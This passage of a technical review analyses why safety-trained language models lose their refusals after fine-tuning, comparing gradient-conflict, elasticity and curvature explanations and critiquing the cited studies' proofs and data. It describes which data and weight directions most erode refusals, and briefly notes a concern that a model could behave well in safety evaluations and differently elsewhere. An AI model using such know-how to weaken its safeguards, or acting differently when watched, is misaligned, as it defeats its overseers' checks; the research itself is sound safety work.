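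Two other studies measured this overlap in the gradients. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found that toxic prompts and prompts that only seem toxic had strongly similar gradients during safety training, and that the refusal rates for both rose together. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) added ordinary requests to the comparison. Their gradients had little in common with those of harmful prompts, while the gradients of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones were much closer. Pairing these harmless prompts with refusals instead of helpful answers increased the similarity further, so the helpful answers were evidently pulling the gradient away from the direction of the harmful prompts' gradients.

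The conflict also appears in reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. The models trained for both often did worse than those trained for one. The two aims shared a substantial fraction of their neurons, and neurons that promoted one aim often suppressed the other.

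The case for this view is reasonable. Safety data contains strong shared features, opposite targets and a minority of examples that could hold the behaviour in place. Safety training is also short compared with pretraining, so a model may have less time to replace a crude cue like the word "kill" with a better one. But the same measurements suggest that the conflict is mostly between harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them, and that everyday requests contribute little to it.

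### Where the conflict sits in the network

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, looked for the conflict inside three chat models. They measured it separately for each attention head, one of the many small units that control which earlier tokens a model draws on. For each head they computed one gradient from 500 harmful prompts, with refusal as the target, and another from 500 exam questions. Their conflict score is

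conflict = (1 − cosine) / 2

It is 0 if the two gradients point the same way, 0.5 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are exactly opposed. The researchers ranked the heads by this score and divided them into quarters. Converted back into cosines, the averages are:

| Model | Most conflicting quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Least conflicting quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.26 | −0.04 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
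| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.14 | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | −0.22 | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Even in the quarter of heads where the gradients conflict most, they oppose each other only mildly on average. Across all heads in each model, the average cosine between them is slightly above zero.

Cai and colleagues also switched off each head in turn to measure how much the exam results and refusals depended on it, then multiplied that measure by the head's gradient conflict score. Few heads had high combined scores, and most of those were in the middle and later layers, roughly the 10th to the 25th.

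The models then received further safety training in which only a quarter of the heads could change. In Qwen, training the highest-scoring quarter lowered the average result on four knowledge and reasoning tests from 76.9 to 54.8, while training the lowest-scoring quarter lowered it only to 73.3. The other two models showed the same pattern with smaller gaps. So the combined score does identify heads where safety training reduces performance on these tests.

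Gradient conflict alone was a less reliable guide. Its correlation with the loss of exam accuracy per unit of safety gained was 0.67 in Mistral, 0.52 in Qwen and −0.13 in Llama, and each figure rests on only four groups of heads. The location of the conflict also depended on the questions. When the researchers replaced the exam questions with school mathematics problems, the quarter of heads with the lowest scores was no longer the best one to train. These results concern how safety training affects other abilities. Cai and colleagues did not test whether ordinary fine-tuning damages refusals more in the conflicting heads.

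Cosines near zero are hard to interpret in large models. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compared the gradients of training examples with the direction from an aligned model's weights back to its pretrained ones. Over all the weights, the cosine was about 0.006 even where there was a real statistical relationship. Two random directions among a billion weights typically have a cosine of around 0.00003, so even 0.006 can be far larger than chance would produce. In one weight matrix, the average cosine was 0.029 over all the weights and 0.119 over the 1,000 that alignment had changed most. As with the cancellation ratio, a small average can hide a strong conflict in a few weights.

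There is also some evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness are not natural opposites inside a model. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) identified directions in the activity of attention heads for each value. In four models, the average angle between the helpful and harmless directions was between 64 and 72 degrees, where 90 would mean unrelated and 180 opposed. Because these directions describe a model's internal activity, they provide little evidence about how a training example would change the weights. Still, they fit better with two aims that share internal mechanisms than with two that are always in conflict.

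### What alternating objectives might leave behind

So far the opposing examples have been in the same training mixture, but developers often switch between objectives, such as imitating good answers and reinforcement learning with various rewards. A 2026 blog post, *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, argues that the result of switching depends on how easily the model can tell which kind of training it is in and how much the objectives gain from sharing the same internal machinery.

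If sharing helps, the post predicts one disposition that works under every objective. If the objectives conflict but the model can tell them apart, it predicts a conditional policy, in which a routing mechanism chooses between separate specialists. If they conflict and the model cannot tell them apart, no stable solution exists, and each phase of training partly overwrites the last, which the post calls "strategy churn".

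Safety would be most fragile if each phase of training overwrites the last, because refusal would reflect whatever the developer trained most recently and a customer's fine-tuning would be the next phase. A shared disposition should last longest, since any training that uses it also maintains it. The durability of a conditional policy is harder to judge. Training on ordinary requests might leave the part of the model that refuses unchanged but alter the routing, so that harmful requests no longer reach it. The post's own concern about conditional policies is that a model could behave well in every safety evaluation and differently elsewhere.

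One commenter doubted that a routing mechanism would form. If developers finish training on one objective before starting on another, the model never has to choose between specialists, because the one for the current objective is always right. A router is useful only if the phases overlap or keep alternating. Safety training usually meets this condition, since refusals and helpful answers appear in the same dataset. Fine-tuning on Alpaca alone doesn't meet it, and nothing in that training would reward the model for keeping its router working.

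The same commenter questioned whether the categories are distinct, because a conditional policy is also a single structure that works everywhere, which is how the post defines a shared disposition. The reply conceded that all three outcomes can count as general strategies and can occur inside one another. This overlap makes the scheme hard to test, because almost any network could fit more than one description.

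Another suggestion in the discussion was that the speed of switching matters, and the refusal score from the previous section can be used to show why. Suppose training alternates between equally long phases of refusal and compliance examples that the model cannot tell apart, and only the length of the phases changes, not the overall data. If each phase lasts 0.1 units of training time, the probability of refusing stays between 49% and 51%, as it would if the examples were mixed. If each phase lasts 10 units, the probability swings between about 13% and 87% because each phase overwrites the effect of the previous one.

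The only experiment in the discussion is consistent with this. Researchers trained small transformers on simple regression problems and changed the set of problems during training. Some models kept updating their memory to fit the latest set, while others learned a general method that also worked on new problems. The more slowly the problems changed, the more often the models overwrote what they had learned. The experiment produced two of the three outcomes, but not a conditional policy, and the researcher who described it was unsure what determined which outcome occurred. Nobody in the discussion tested a chat model.

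### What the balance view still lacks

The most direct test would use a finished chat model whose developer has published the training data. A researcher would compute the gradients of the refusal examples and the helpful examples at the final weights, combine them in their real proportions, and report how large they were before being combined and how much cancelled. Cai and colleagues came closest, since they measured finished chat models, but they used their own prompts and exam questions instead of the developers' data. A cosine also ignores the lengths of the gradients, so with a cosine of −0.26, the gradients could be strong enough to hold refusal in place or too weak to matter.

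Benign fine-tuning poses another difficulty for the balance view. If the main conflict is between harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them, fine-tuning on Alpaca removes almost all of both, so the loss of the refusals does not by itself tip the balance. A defender of the view has to show that everyday instructions push the shared features towards compliance, even though their gradients have little in common with those of harmful prompts.

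It also isn't obvious that a balance should be fragile. In the one-number model, stronger opposing pulls made the balance harder to shift, and how long refusals lasted after data was withdrawn depended on the starting margin. In Rosenfeld and Risteski's account, the steep walls of a narrow valley would explain fragility, but a loss can have steep walls without any opposition between examples. To separate the effect of opposition from that of curvature, researchers would need models with the same refusal margin and curvature but different amounts of opposition, all fine-tuned on the same data. If opposition itself makes safety fragile, the models with more of it should lose their refusals sooner.

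## The view that aligned models are pulled back toward pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) set out the elasticity view in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. On this view, refusals are fragile because there is so little alignment data compared with pretraining data. A revised version of the paper won a best paper award at the 2025 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

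Under this definition, a model is elastic if a simple training procedure can bring it close to its state before alignment, using much less data than alignment took. Elasticity has two parts, resistance and rebound. Resistance is the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behaviour during alignment. Rebound is the tendency of an aligned model to return quickly when later training opposes the alignment, and to return faster the more thoroughly it was aligned. All four views could accept that this happens, since ten harmful examples can undo safety training whatever the cause. This view differs in claiming that the amount of pretraining data causes the return.

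### Training as compression

The theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A good compressor gives likely tokens shorter codes, using about −log₂ p bits for a token with probability p. In the textbook example, "all" had a probability of 0.44 and would take 1.2 bits, while a token with a probability of 0.01 would take 6.6. This code length is the usual loss in different units, so lowering the loss also shortens the compressed text. The compression rate is the compressed length divided by the original length.

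Ji and colleagues then imagine one model that compresses the pretraining, alignment and fine-tuning data together. They arrange possible answers in a branching tree with a probability at each node, and assume that a model of limited size can represent only the top levels. Within those levels, each of the model's probabilities is the average of the three datasets' probabilities, weighted by dataset size. They also assume the probabilities follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few answers are much more likely than the rest.

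Their theorem concerns a fine-tuning dataset that is much smaller than the alignment dataset, which in turn is much smaller than the pretraining dataset. As the fine-tuning dataset grows, the fit to both older datasets gets worse, and

change for alignment data ≈ constant × (pretraining size ÷ alignment size) × change for pretraining data

If pretraining used a thousand times as much data as alignment, a small amount of further training data would harm the fit to the alignment data roughly a thousand times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. The paper compares the two datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the stiffer spring, which represents the larger dataset, lengthens less.

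### Does the theorem apply to fine-tuning?

A small example shows where the inverse proportion comes from. Take 10,000 pretraining examples, 10% of which are refusals, and 100 alignment examples, 90% of which are refusals. If the model cannot tell the two kinds apart, the refusal probability that best fits the pooled data is 1,090/10,100, or 10.8%. Adding ten compliance examples lowers it slightly. The average loss on the alignment data then rises by 0.00088, while the average loss on the pretraining data falls by about a hundredth as much, in inverse proportion to the dataset sizes. If the ten new examples are refusals instead, the alignment loss falls and the pretraining loss rises.

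The balance condition explains both results. At a minimum of the pooled loss, a very small change in the weights leaves the total unchanged, so

pretraining size × change in pretraining loss = −(alignment size × change in alignment loss)

The two losses cannot both rise, which contradicts the theorem. The error comes from an approximation in the proof that drops a term as large as the result for the pretraining data, and restoring the term reverses the sign. The paper's definition of its normalised compression rate also has a sign problem. As printed, larger values mean better compression, but the text says smaller values do.

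The inverse proportion still holds after these corrections, and it does not depend on the tree or the Pareto assumption. But it no longer implies a general pull toward pretraining, because which dataset the model gets worse on depends on the content of the new data. So in a jointly fitted model, elasticity is a special case of the balance view in which one side is far larger than the other.

The assumption of a joint fit is a bigger problem. The model in the example refuses only 10.8% of the time because it has just a hundred alignment examples among 10,000 others. A real aligned model refuses far more often because its developers train it on the alignment data last instead of mixing that data with the rest. Customers then fine-tune it without the pretraining or alignment data, which is data withdrawal. Each training step depends only on the current weights and the new data, so the number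 of pretraining tokens no longer directly affects the result. Pretraining can still have an influence through the weights, since it may have made some behaviours much easier to learn than others. The theorem does not cover this possibility, so the case for elasticity depends on experiments.

### Resistance: is going back easier than going forward?

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned the base models Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B separately on Alpaca, on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and on safe answers from BeaverTails (a collection of safe and unsafe replies). In each run, they saved checkpoints after one third, two thirds and all of the data. Each checkpoint then answered a set of new prompts. Forward training taught an earlier checkpoint to imitate a later one's answers, and inverse training taught a later checkpoint to imitate an earlier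 one's.

The inverse loss was lower than the forward loss in all 27 comparisons. For Llama-3-8B on Alpaca, for example, it was 0.227 between the second and third checkpoints, against 0.323 for the forward loss. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721 for Llama-2-7B on TruthfulQA, and the paper gives no error bars for them. Still, such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the comparisons share checkpoints.

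A more likely explanation is that inverse training always starts from the checkpoint with more training in answering instructions, which may give it a lower loss on any set of answers. The published losses allow a partial check, because the second checkpoint was trained on answers from both the first and the third. If models are pulled back toward pretraining, the second checkpoint should have a lower loss on the first checkpoint's answers than on the third's.

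| Model | Alpaca: back to 1 / on to 3 | TruthfulQA: back to 1 / on to 3 | BeaverTails: back to 1 / on to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.159 / 0.214 | 0.191 / 0.172 | 0.273 / 0.269 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.177 / 0.241 | 0.170 / 0.164 | 0.242 / 0.233 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.254 / 0.323 | 0.212 / 0.217 | 0.210 / 0.243 |

Training back toward an earlier checkpoint had the lower loss in only five of the nine cases, and in only one of the three that used safety data. The pattern is much clearer when the answers are the same and the starting checkpoint differs. In eight of nine cases, the third checkpoint had a lower loss than the first on the second checkpoint's answers. So the amount of earlier training seems to matter more than the direction.

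This check also has a weakness, because the first and third checkpoints gave different answers. The loss on a set of answers includes their unpredictability, which training can't remove. If one checkpoint writes more predictable answers, imitating it gives a lower loss in either direction. A better test would subtract each checkpoint's loss on its own answers.

### Rebound: do better-aligned models fall further?

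The rebound experiment bears more directly on whether refusals are fragile. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. In one version, the examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews, and the score was the share of the model's reviews that a classifier rated as favourable. The other version used safe and unsafe answers from BeaverTails, and a separate model scored safety.

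Models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse than those of models with less. Most of the fall came early, and then the scores levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast early fall to rebound, which happens while the model is far from its pretraining behaviour, and the slower change afterwards to resistance, which happens once it is close.

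The levelling off is weak evidence for this, since any model learns more slowly as its predictions approach the new targets. The crossing of the curves is more interesting. If two models differed only in the refusal score from the earlier sections and received the same data, the one that started higher would stay higher, so the longer training must have changed something besides the score.

The quick fall may have causes other than a stronger pull toward pretraining, however. Two models with the same output can respond very differently to the same training step, as in the earlier example with two weights. Training on more positive examples may enlarge the weights behind a behaviour, so that later steps change the behaviour more in either direction. The negative data also taught the opposite behaviour directly, which could be enough to make a model fall quickly.

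Rebound grew with model size. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. Ji and colleagues saw the same trend with more pretraining, both in TinyLlama checkpoints saved after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens and in earlier ones from 0.1 to 1.0 trillion. On the film reviews, the effect persisted when they used preference training for the reversal, and when they trained on the negative examples before the positive ones. A model with 72 billion weights also rebounded.

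The pretraining result is the most direct support for the elasticity view, but a larger or longer-trained model may simply learn faster from any data. It would then pick up the negative examples sooner without being pulled back toward pretraining. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare how fast each model learns something unrelated to its earlier alignment. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment, or establish how much pretraining it requires.

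### Does benign fine-tuning lead back to the base model?

Under any theory, unsafe examples should push a model toward unsafe answers, so a better test of elasticity is whether benign data also move a model closer to its pretrained version. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach and colleagues fine-tuned two aligned models on sets of 3,000 Dolly examples, chosen by the length of their gradients or at random. They then measured how much each fine-tuned model differed from the pretrained and aligned versions, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical.

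| Model | Examples | Divergence from pretrained | Divergence from aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | longest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | random | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | middling gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | longest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | middling gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Fine-tuned models that had moved further from their aligned versions were closer to their pretrained ones, as elasticity predicts. But the comparison doesn't include how far the aligned models were from the pretrained ones before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of that distance fine-tuning reversed. All the Llama models remained much closer to the aligned version. The examples with the largest gradients were mostly short-answer tasks, and aligned models usually write longer answers, so some of the shift may be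 a change of format.

Evidence from the gradients is weaker. In Qwen's final layer, Bach and colleagues found a cosine of 0.119 between the gradients and the direction back to the pretrained weights for the examples with the longest gradients. The cosine was 0.104 for examples with mid-length gradients, and in the middle layers the difference between the two groups disappeared. The researchers call this support preliminary.

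The view also has trouble explaining why the subject of the new data matters. In the comparison of 138 fine-tuned models, mathematics problems mostly weakened refusal less than Alpaca did. If pretraining pulls on a model regardless of what it learns next, the two should weaken refusal about equally. A defender could reply that mathematics changes the weights less, but then the explanation would have to include the size and direction of the new gradients as well as the amount of pretraining.

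*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* presents the most specific published challenge. Huang, Chen and Dong trained base models on safe answers and then on unsafe ones until their safety rate was back at its original level. If the models had returned to their earlier state, the safe answers should have been no more likely than before. But after the unsafe training, Gemma-2-2B's average log-probability per token on those answers was −1.15 when it had been given 128 steps of safety training and −1.04 when it had been given 1,024, compared with −1.38 originally. The typical probability of a token had risen from 25% to between 32% and 35%, although the model's measured safety was the same. Log-probability is closely related to compression, so this test uses nearly the same measure as the elasticity theory. Huang, Chen and Dong consider the result compatible with a pull toward pretraining, but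 such a pull does not explain why traces of the safety training remain, or why they help a model relearn it faster.

### Rebound and driving forces

Huang, Chen and Dong also offer their own theory of rebound. Their alignment score, S, is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, averaged over prompts. For an answer of a single token, the change in one small training step is

change in S = learning rate × S(1 − S) × (rebound force + driving force)

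The driving force is positive if the new data resemble the model's aligned answers more than its other answers, and negative if the reverse is true. The rebound force depends on the model's current answers. Both forces also depend on the kernel, which describes how training on one prompt affects the scores on another.

The simplest case is the identity kernel, in which training on one token's score leaves all the other scores alone. Then

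rebound force = −S × purity of aligned answers + (1 − S) × purity of other answers

Purity is the sum of the squared probabilities within a group of answers. It is 1 if the model always gives the same answer, 0.5 if it gives two answers equally often, and 0.1 if it gives ten equally often.

Suppose 90% of a model's output is aligned, and the aligned answers have a purity of 0.5 while the others have a purity of 0.1. The rebound force is −0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.44. If the aligned answers are as varied as the others, with a purity of 0.1, the force is only −0.08. A model that always refuses in the same few words should therefore lose its refusals more easily than one that refuses in many different ways.

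The factor S(1 − S) complicates the claim that better-aligned models rebound faster. At 90% alignment the factor is 0.09, so a rebound force of −0.44 lowers the score by 0.040 times the learning rate. If alignment rises to 99% with the same purities, the force grows to −0.49 but the factor shrinks to 0.0099, so the score falls only about an eighth as fast. The forces act directly on the margin, which can fall while the score stays steady, as in the one-number model.

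The formula for the rebound force does not include pretraining data, so it is also misleading to describe the force as a pull toward pretraining. The two forces come from splitting the usual gradient, target minus prediction, into two parts. If the new data have the same distribution as the model's own answers, the driving force in the example is +0.44 and exactly cancels the rebound force, so the model changes only when the new data differ from what it already does.

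The theory also applies to misaligned models. In the same study, models that had learned broadly harmful behaviour from bad advice recovered after a few steps of training on good advice. Both aligned and misaligned models returned rapidly to their starting level, however long the first stage of training had lasted. Elasticity would predict this return, but so would a theory in which models readily learn whatever they are trained on last.

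### Is less varied safety data easier to undo?

Huang, Chen and Dong tested the effect of variety using four sets of refusals to the same harmful prompts. In the least varied set, every answer was the same sentence. The next used ten stock refusals, the third used refusals written by Qwen3-8B, and the most varied set had those refusals rewritten in ten styles, from poetic to technical. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on each set, and trained them further on either unsafe answers or the Alpaca dataset.

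Models with narrower safety data were less safe after the first stage. In the second stage, they also lost safety faster, even when compared from the same safety rate. The theory predicts this pattern, which held for both models and both kinds of new data. The experiment used three random seeds for each condition and is the best evidence for the role of purity.

The sets differed in more than variety, though. A stock refusal is one short sentence, while a model-written one can explain what is wrong with the request, which may teach the model more about when to refuse. The researchers also ranked the sets by how they had made them, without measuring purity or either force in the trained models. A fairer test would vary only the number of different wordings, keeping the refusals' length and content the same.

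They argue that Alpaca isolates the rebound force because the dataset has little to do with safety. There are two reasons to doubt this. An aligned model already predicts recipe answers fairly well, so the rebound and driving forces should largely cancel on a recipe prompt. All the models had also trained on Alpaca before seeing any refusals, so the second stage returned them to familiar data. These problems don't explain why the narrower sets did worse, but they make it hard to say how much of the loss came from rebound.

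### Does more safety training make the loss faster?

An experiment by Guo and colleagues is a counterexample to the claim that deeper alignment reverses faster. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra safety training on either 256 or 10,000 harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal. Both amounts of training lowered the attack success rate to 0%, from 6.2% for the original Llama model and 7.3% for the original Qwen. The table gives the rates after full fine-tuning on benign data.

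| Model | Benign data | No extra safety examples | 256 safety examples | 10,000 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 100 from Alpaca | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 100 from Dolly | 66.9% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 5,000 from Alpaca | 71.2% | 74.8% | 67.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 100 from Alpaca | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 100 from Dolly | 73.6% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 5,000 from Alpaca | 57.9% | 69.4% | 57.6% |

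The models with 10,000 safety examples did better than those with 256 in every row. They usually also did better with LoRA and with ASAM, a training method that favours flat regions of the loss. The two exceptions were in Qwen after 100 Alpaca examples, where the model with 10,000 safety examples had the higher attack success rate, at 2.5% against 0.1% with LoRA and 24.5% against 18.7% with ASAM. Each figure is an average over only two seeds. Differences of about five points, like the one between the two Qwen models in the fourth row, are no larger than the typical gap between seeds in the study of 138 models. The 26-point difference in the first row is harder to attribute to variation between seeds.

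The models with 256 safety examples also ended up less safe than those with no extra safety training in every row, even though they started out safer. The curves in the rebound experiment crossed in much the same way. So the comparison supports Ji and colleagues for a small amount of safety training but contradicts them for a large one. The margin may explain the contradiction. Both versions refused everything at first, but training on 10,000 examples took about 2,500 steps instead of 64, which could have left a much larger margin for fine-tuning to wear down.

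The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because their fine-tuning data differ. Ji and colleagues reversed the safety training with unsafe answers, every one of which trains the model against refusing. Guo and colleagues used Alpaca and Dolly, which affect refusal only through their overlap with it. More safety training may reduce that overlap even if it also makes a model respond more to data that directly opposes refusal. Ji and colleagues also started from base models, while Guo and colleagues started from finished chat models.

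Variety might account for some of the difference, because 10,000 harmful prompts cover a wider range of requests than 256. But the larger sets in the rebound experiment presumably had more variety too, and the models trained on them deteriorated faster. The results of Guo and colleagues are more relevant to a customer with harmless data. In those results, a large amount of extra safety training usually slowed the damage but did not come close to preventing it.

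## The view that curvature matters more than conflict

Two studies from 2026 use Fisher information to argue that a few sharply curved directions in weight space make refusals fragile, whether or not other examples pull against them.

### Fisher information

Fisher information is a matrix, F, that measures how strongly small weight changes alter a model's output probabilities. When the weights move by a small amount Δ, the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities is about

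½ΔᵀFΔ

This makes F the curvature of the KL divergence (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019, *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*).

Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and a refusal margin of 3u + 4v. If it refuses with probability 0.9, its Fisher matrix is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 times the matrix with rows (9, 12) and (12, 16). Lowering u by 0.06 and v by 0.08 is a step of length 0.1 that reduces the margin by 0.5 and the probability of refusing to about 0.85. A step of the same length that raises u by 0.08 and lowers v by 0.06 leaves the margin unchanged. The curvature is 2.25 in the first direction and zero in the second. These values are the matrix's eigenvalues, and researchers loosely call a matrix low-rank if only a few of its eigenvalues are large.

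The curvature and balance views are less separate than they look, because opposing gradients also produce Fisher curvature. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) defines the Fisher matrix as the covariance of log-probability gradients over answers drawn from the model itself. As in the one-number model, the pulls from refusals and compliance cancel on average, but their squares average 0.09, which is the factor in the matrix. When a model fits its data well, the loss curves sharply along a direction because different answers pull the weights opposite ways along it.

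### How unrelated training could reach a few directions

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why training a model on recipes often harms its refusals, even though safety seems to depend on only a small part of the network. In earlier pruning experiments, removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed safety, while removing a random 3% made little difference. If safety depended on 100 directions out of eight billion, a random update would have, on average, only one eighty-millionth of its squared length in those directions, so training on recipes should almost never harm refusals.

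Their answer is that fine-tuning starts out in a harmless direction and then bends towards a harmful one. This happens under three conditions:

- Low-rank sensitivity: nearly all the Fisher curvature for a skill, such as refusing, lies in a few directions.
- Initial orthogonality: the fine-tuning gradient is at first almost perpendicular to those directions.
- Curvature coupling: as the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions at more than some minimum rate.

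The derivation follows gradient descent with very small steps. After a short time t, the weights have moved by

−tg + ½t²Hg + smaller terms

where g is the initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss and H is the Hessian of that loss. The first term hardly touches the sensitive directions, because of the initial orthogonality. The second does, because of the coupling, so movement in the sensitive directions grows as t². The loss of safety grows with the square of that movement, and so as t⁴. Doubling the early training time multiplies this lower bound on the damage by 16.

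Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, where refusal depends only on v and the fine-tuning loss is −u + uv. At u = v = 0, the gradient is −1 for u and 0 for v, so training at first raises u and leaves v unchanged. But the gradient for v equals u, so training lowers v as u grows. After time t, u is about t and v is about −t²/2. With a curvature of 1, the loss of safety is about t⁴/8, which is 0.0000125 at t = 0.1 and 0.0002 at t = 0.2.

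The law can hold only in an early window. At the very start, any slight initial overlap with the sensitive directions causes movement proportional to t, which is larger than t². Later, the neglected terms dominate.

The proof also has a gap. It subtracts an error of order t³, which for small t is larger than the t⁴ term, so all three conditions can hold without the predicted damage. If refusal in the example depends on v + u²/2 instead of v, the fall in v and the rise in u² almost cancel, and the damage grows only as t⁸. This happens because the sensitive direction turns as the weights move. An appendix to the paper allows for such turning only if the coupling outweighs it, and Springer and colleagues measured neither. The quartic law therefore describes one way damage can grow, not a guaranteed minimum.

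### Does the theory leave room for a balance?

The theory's main assumption is that the aligned model is already optimal for every skill, so its answer probabilities exactly match the ideal ones. The average gradients for refusals and for helpful answers are then both zero. The theory therefore cannot show that curvature matters more than conflict between these gradients, because it excludes models in which such a conflict holds the weights in place.

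The weaker assumption in the appendix is that, for every small step Δ in any direction, the loss of safety is at least ½ΔᵀFΔ minus a constant times the cube of the step's length. The model no longer has to match the ideal probabilities, but its refusal gradient must still be zero. If the gradient's size were 0.1, a step of length 0.01 in the direction that favours refusal would improve the refusal score by about 0.001, while the assumption permits at most 0.000001 times the constant. As the step shrinks, the permitted improvement shrinks faster than the actual one, so no constant is large enough for every small step.

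At a balanced minimum between refusals and helpful answers, the refusal gradient is not zero. A small movement against refusal then costs safety in direct proportion to its size, which changes the expected growth of the damage:

| Refusal gradient at the start | How fine-tuning reaches the sensitive direction | Movement | Loss of safety | Effect of doubling the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Directly | t | t² | × 4 |
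| Zero | Through coupling | t² | t⁴ | × 16 |
| Not zero | Directly | t | t | × 2 |
| Not zero | Through coupling | t² | t² | × 4 |

Carefully measuring how fast early damage grows could tell some of these cases apart, though growth as t² would fit two of them. Springer and colleagues did not measure this rate.

### Testing for sensitive directions

Their experiments concern the first condition and the overlap between fine-tuning and the sensitive directions. They computed gradients on 100 safe answers and found that a few eigenvalues dominated in every type of weight matrix. However, a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so this one, with 4,096 rows, would have looked somewhat low-rank regardless.

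The team then fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets. They calculated an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, from each model's weight changes, and a judge rated the harmfulness of its answers from 1 to 5. After full fine-tuning, the overlap score mostly separated ordinary data from more damaging data such as bad medical advice. One exception was a set of 100 Alpaca examples that other researchers had selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. This set raised Llama's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70, but its overlap score was not unusual. Qwen's harmfulness reached 3.42 after training on 100 school mathematics problems, close to the 3.86 it reached after bad medical advice, although the team classed the mathematics data as low-overlap.

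With LoRA, the overlap score did not clearly track harmfulness. Some LoRA runs did no damage. Llama's harmfulness score was 1.10 after training on dialogue summaries and again after training on mathematics problems. The overlap score also rises with the square of the update's length, so a high score may simply mean that a model changed a lot. Springer and colleagues found that calculating the coupling itself would take too much computation.

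The puzzle may have a simpler solution, because fine-tuning updates are not random. The directions that matter for safety may also matter for other abilities, in which case ordinary training would move along them from the first step, without having to bend towards them. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, found evidence for this in five Llama and Qwen models. They identified the main directions in which alignment had changed the weights, then fine-tuned the models further and kept only the part of the update in those directions. This part improved mathematical ability more after mathematics training, and increased harmfulness more after harmful training, than equally large parts in random directions did. Removing those directions from an update trained on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers reduced both harmfulness and mathematical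 ability. They defined the directions by past weight changes instead of Fisher information, so these may not be the directions in the quartic law.

### Curvature before and after fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues studied how curvature changes during and after safety training. They used the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct models described earlier, with and without extra safety training. For each weight matrix in Llama, they estimated the Fisher information from 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals and, for comparison, from 100 science questions paired with correct answers.

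Before the extra safety training, the largest eigenvalue made up 0.491 of the sum of the top 64 for safety and 0.271 for science. In the second-to-last layer, the shares were 0.718 and 0.223. Both estimates used 100 examples, so sample size does not explain the difference. The wording of the answers might explain it, since refusals resemble one another more than answers to science questions do.

Extra safety training on 10,000 prompts cut the largest eigenvalue to roughly a hundredth of its previous value in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it 11.2-fold in one matrix of the last layer, while the middle layers became even flatter. Fine-tuning on science questions raised it only 1.2-fold in the same matrix. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests, but that fine-tuning disrupts the route from recognition to refusal near the output.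 They add that benign examples chosen for low conflict still did much of the damage, and that a few safety examples restored the refusals.

However, the measurements may not show curvature. Proper Fisher information averages over answers drawn from the model, but Guo and colleagues used fixed refusals, and Springer and colleagues used fixed safe answers. Using fixed answers gives a different matrix, the "empirical Fisher". Kunstner and colleagues show that this matrix does not generally capture curvature.

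In the one-number refusal model, where s is the probability of refusing, the Fisher information is s(1 − s), while the version with refusal as the fixed target is (1 − s)². If safety training raises s from 0.9 to 0.99, the fixed-target version falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, a hundredfold flattening that occurs only because refusal has become more probable. If fine-tuning then raises the probability of compliance from 1% to 3.3%, the fixed-target version rises about elevenfold. Some of the sharpening that Guo and colleagues measured may therefore be a result of weaker refusals rather than their cause.

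### What the patching experiment shows

Guo and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the last layers cause the loss of refusal. They ran the same harmful prompt through a model with extra safety training and through its fine-tuned version. They then copied one layer's internal state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the position where the answer begins. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. Copying in the other direction turned the safe model's margin negative.

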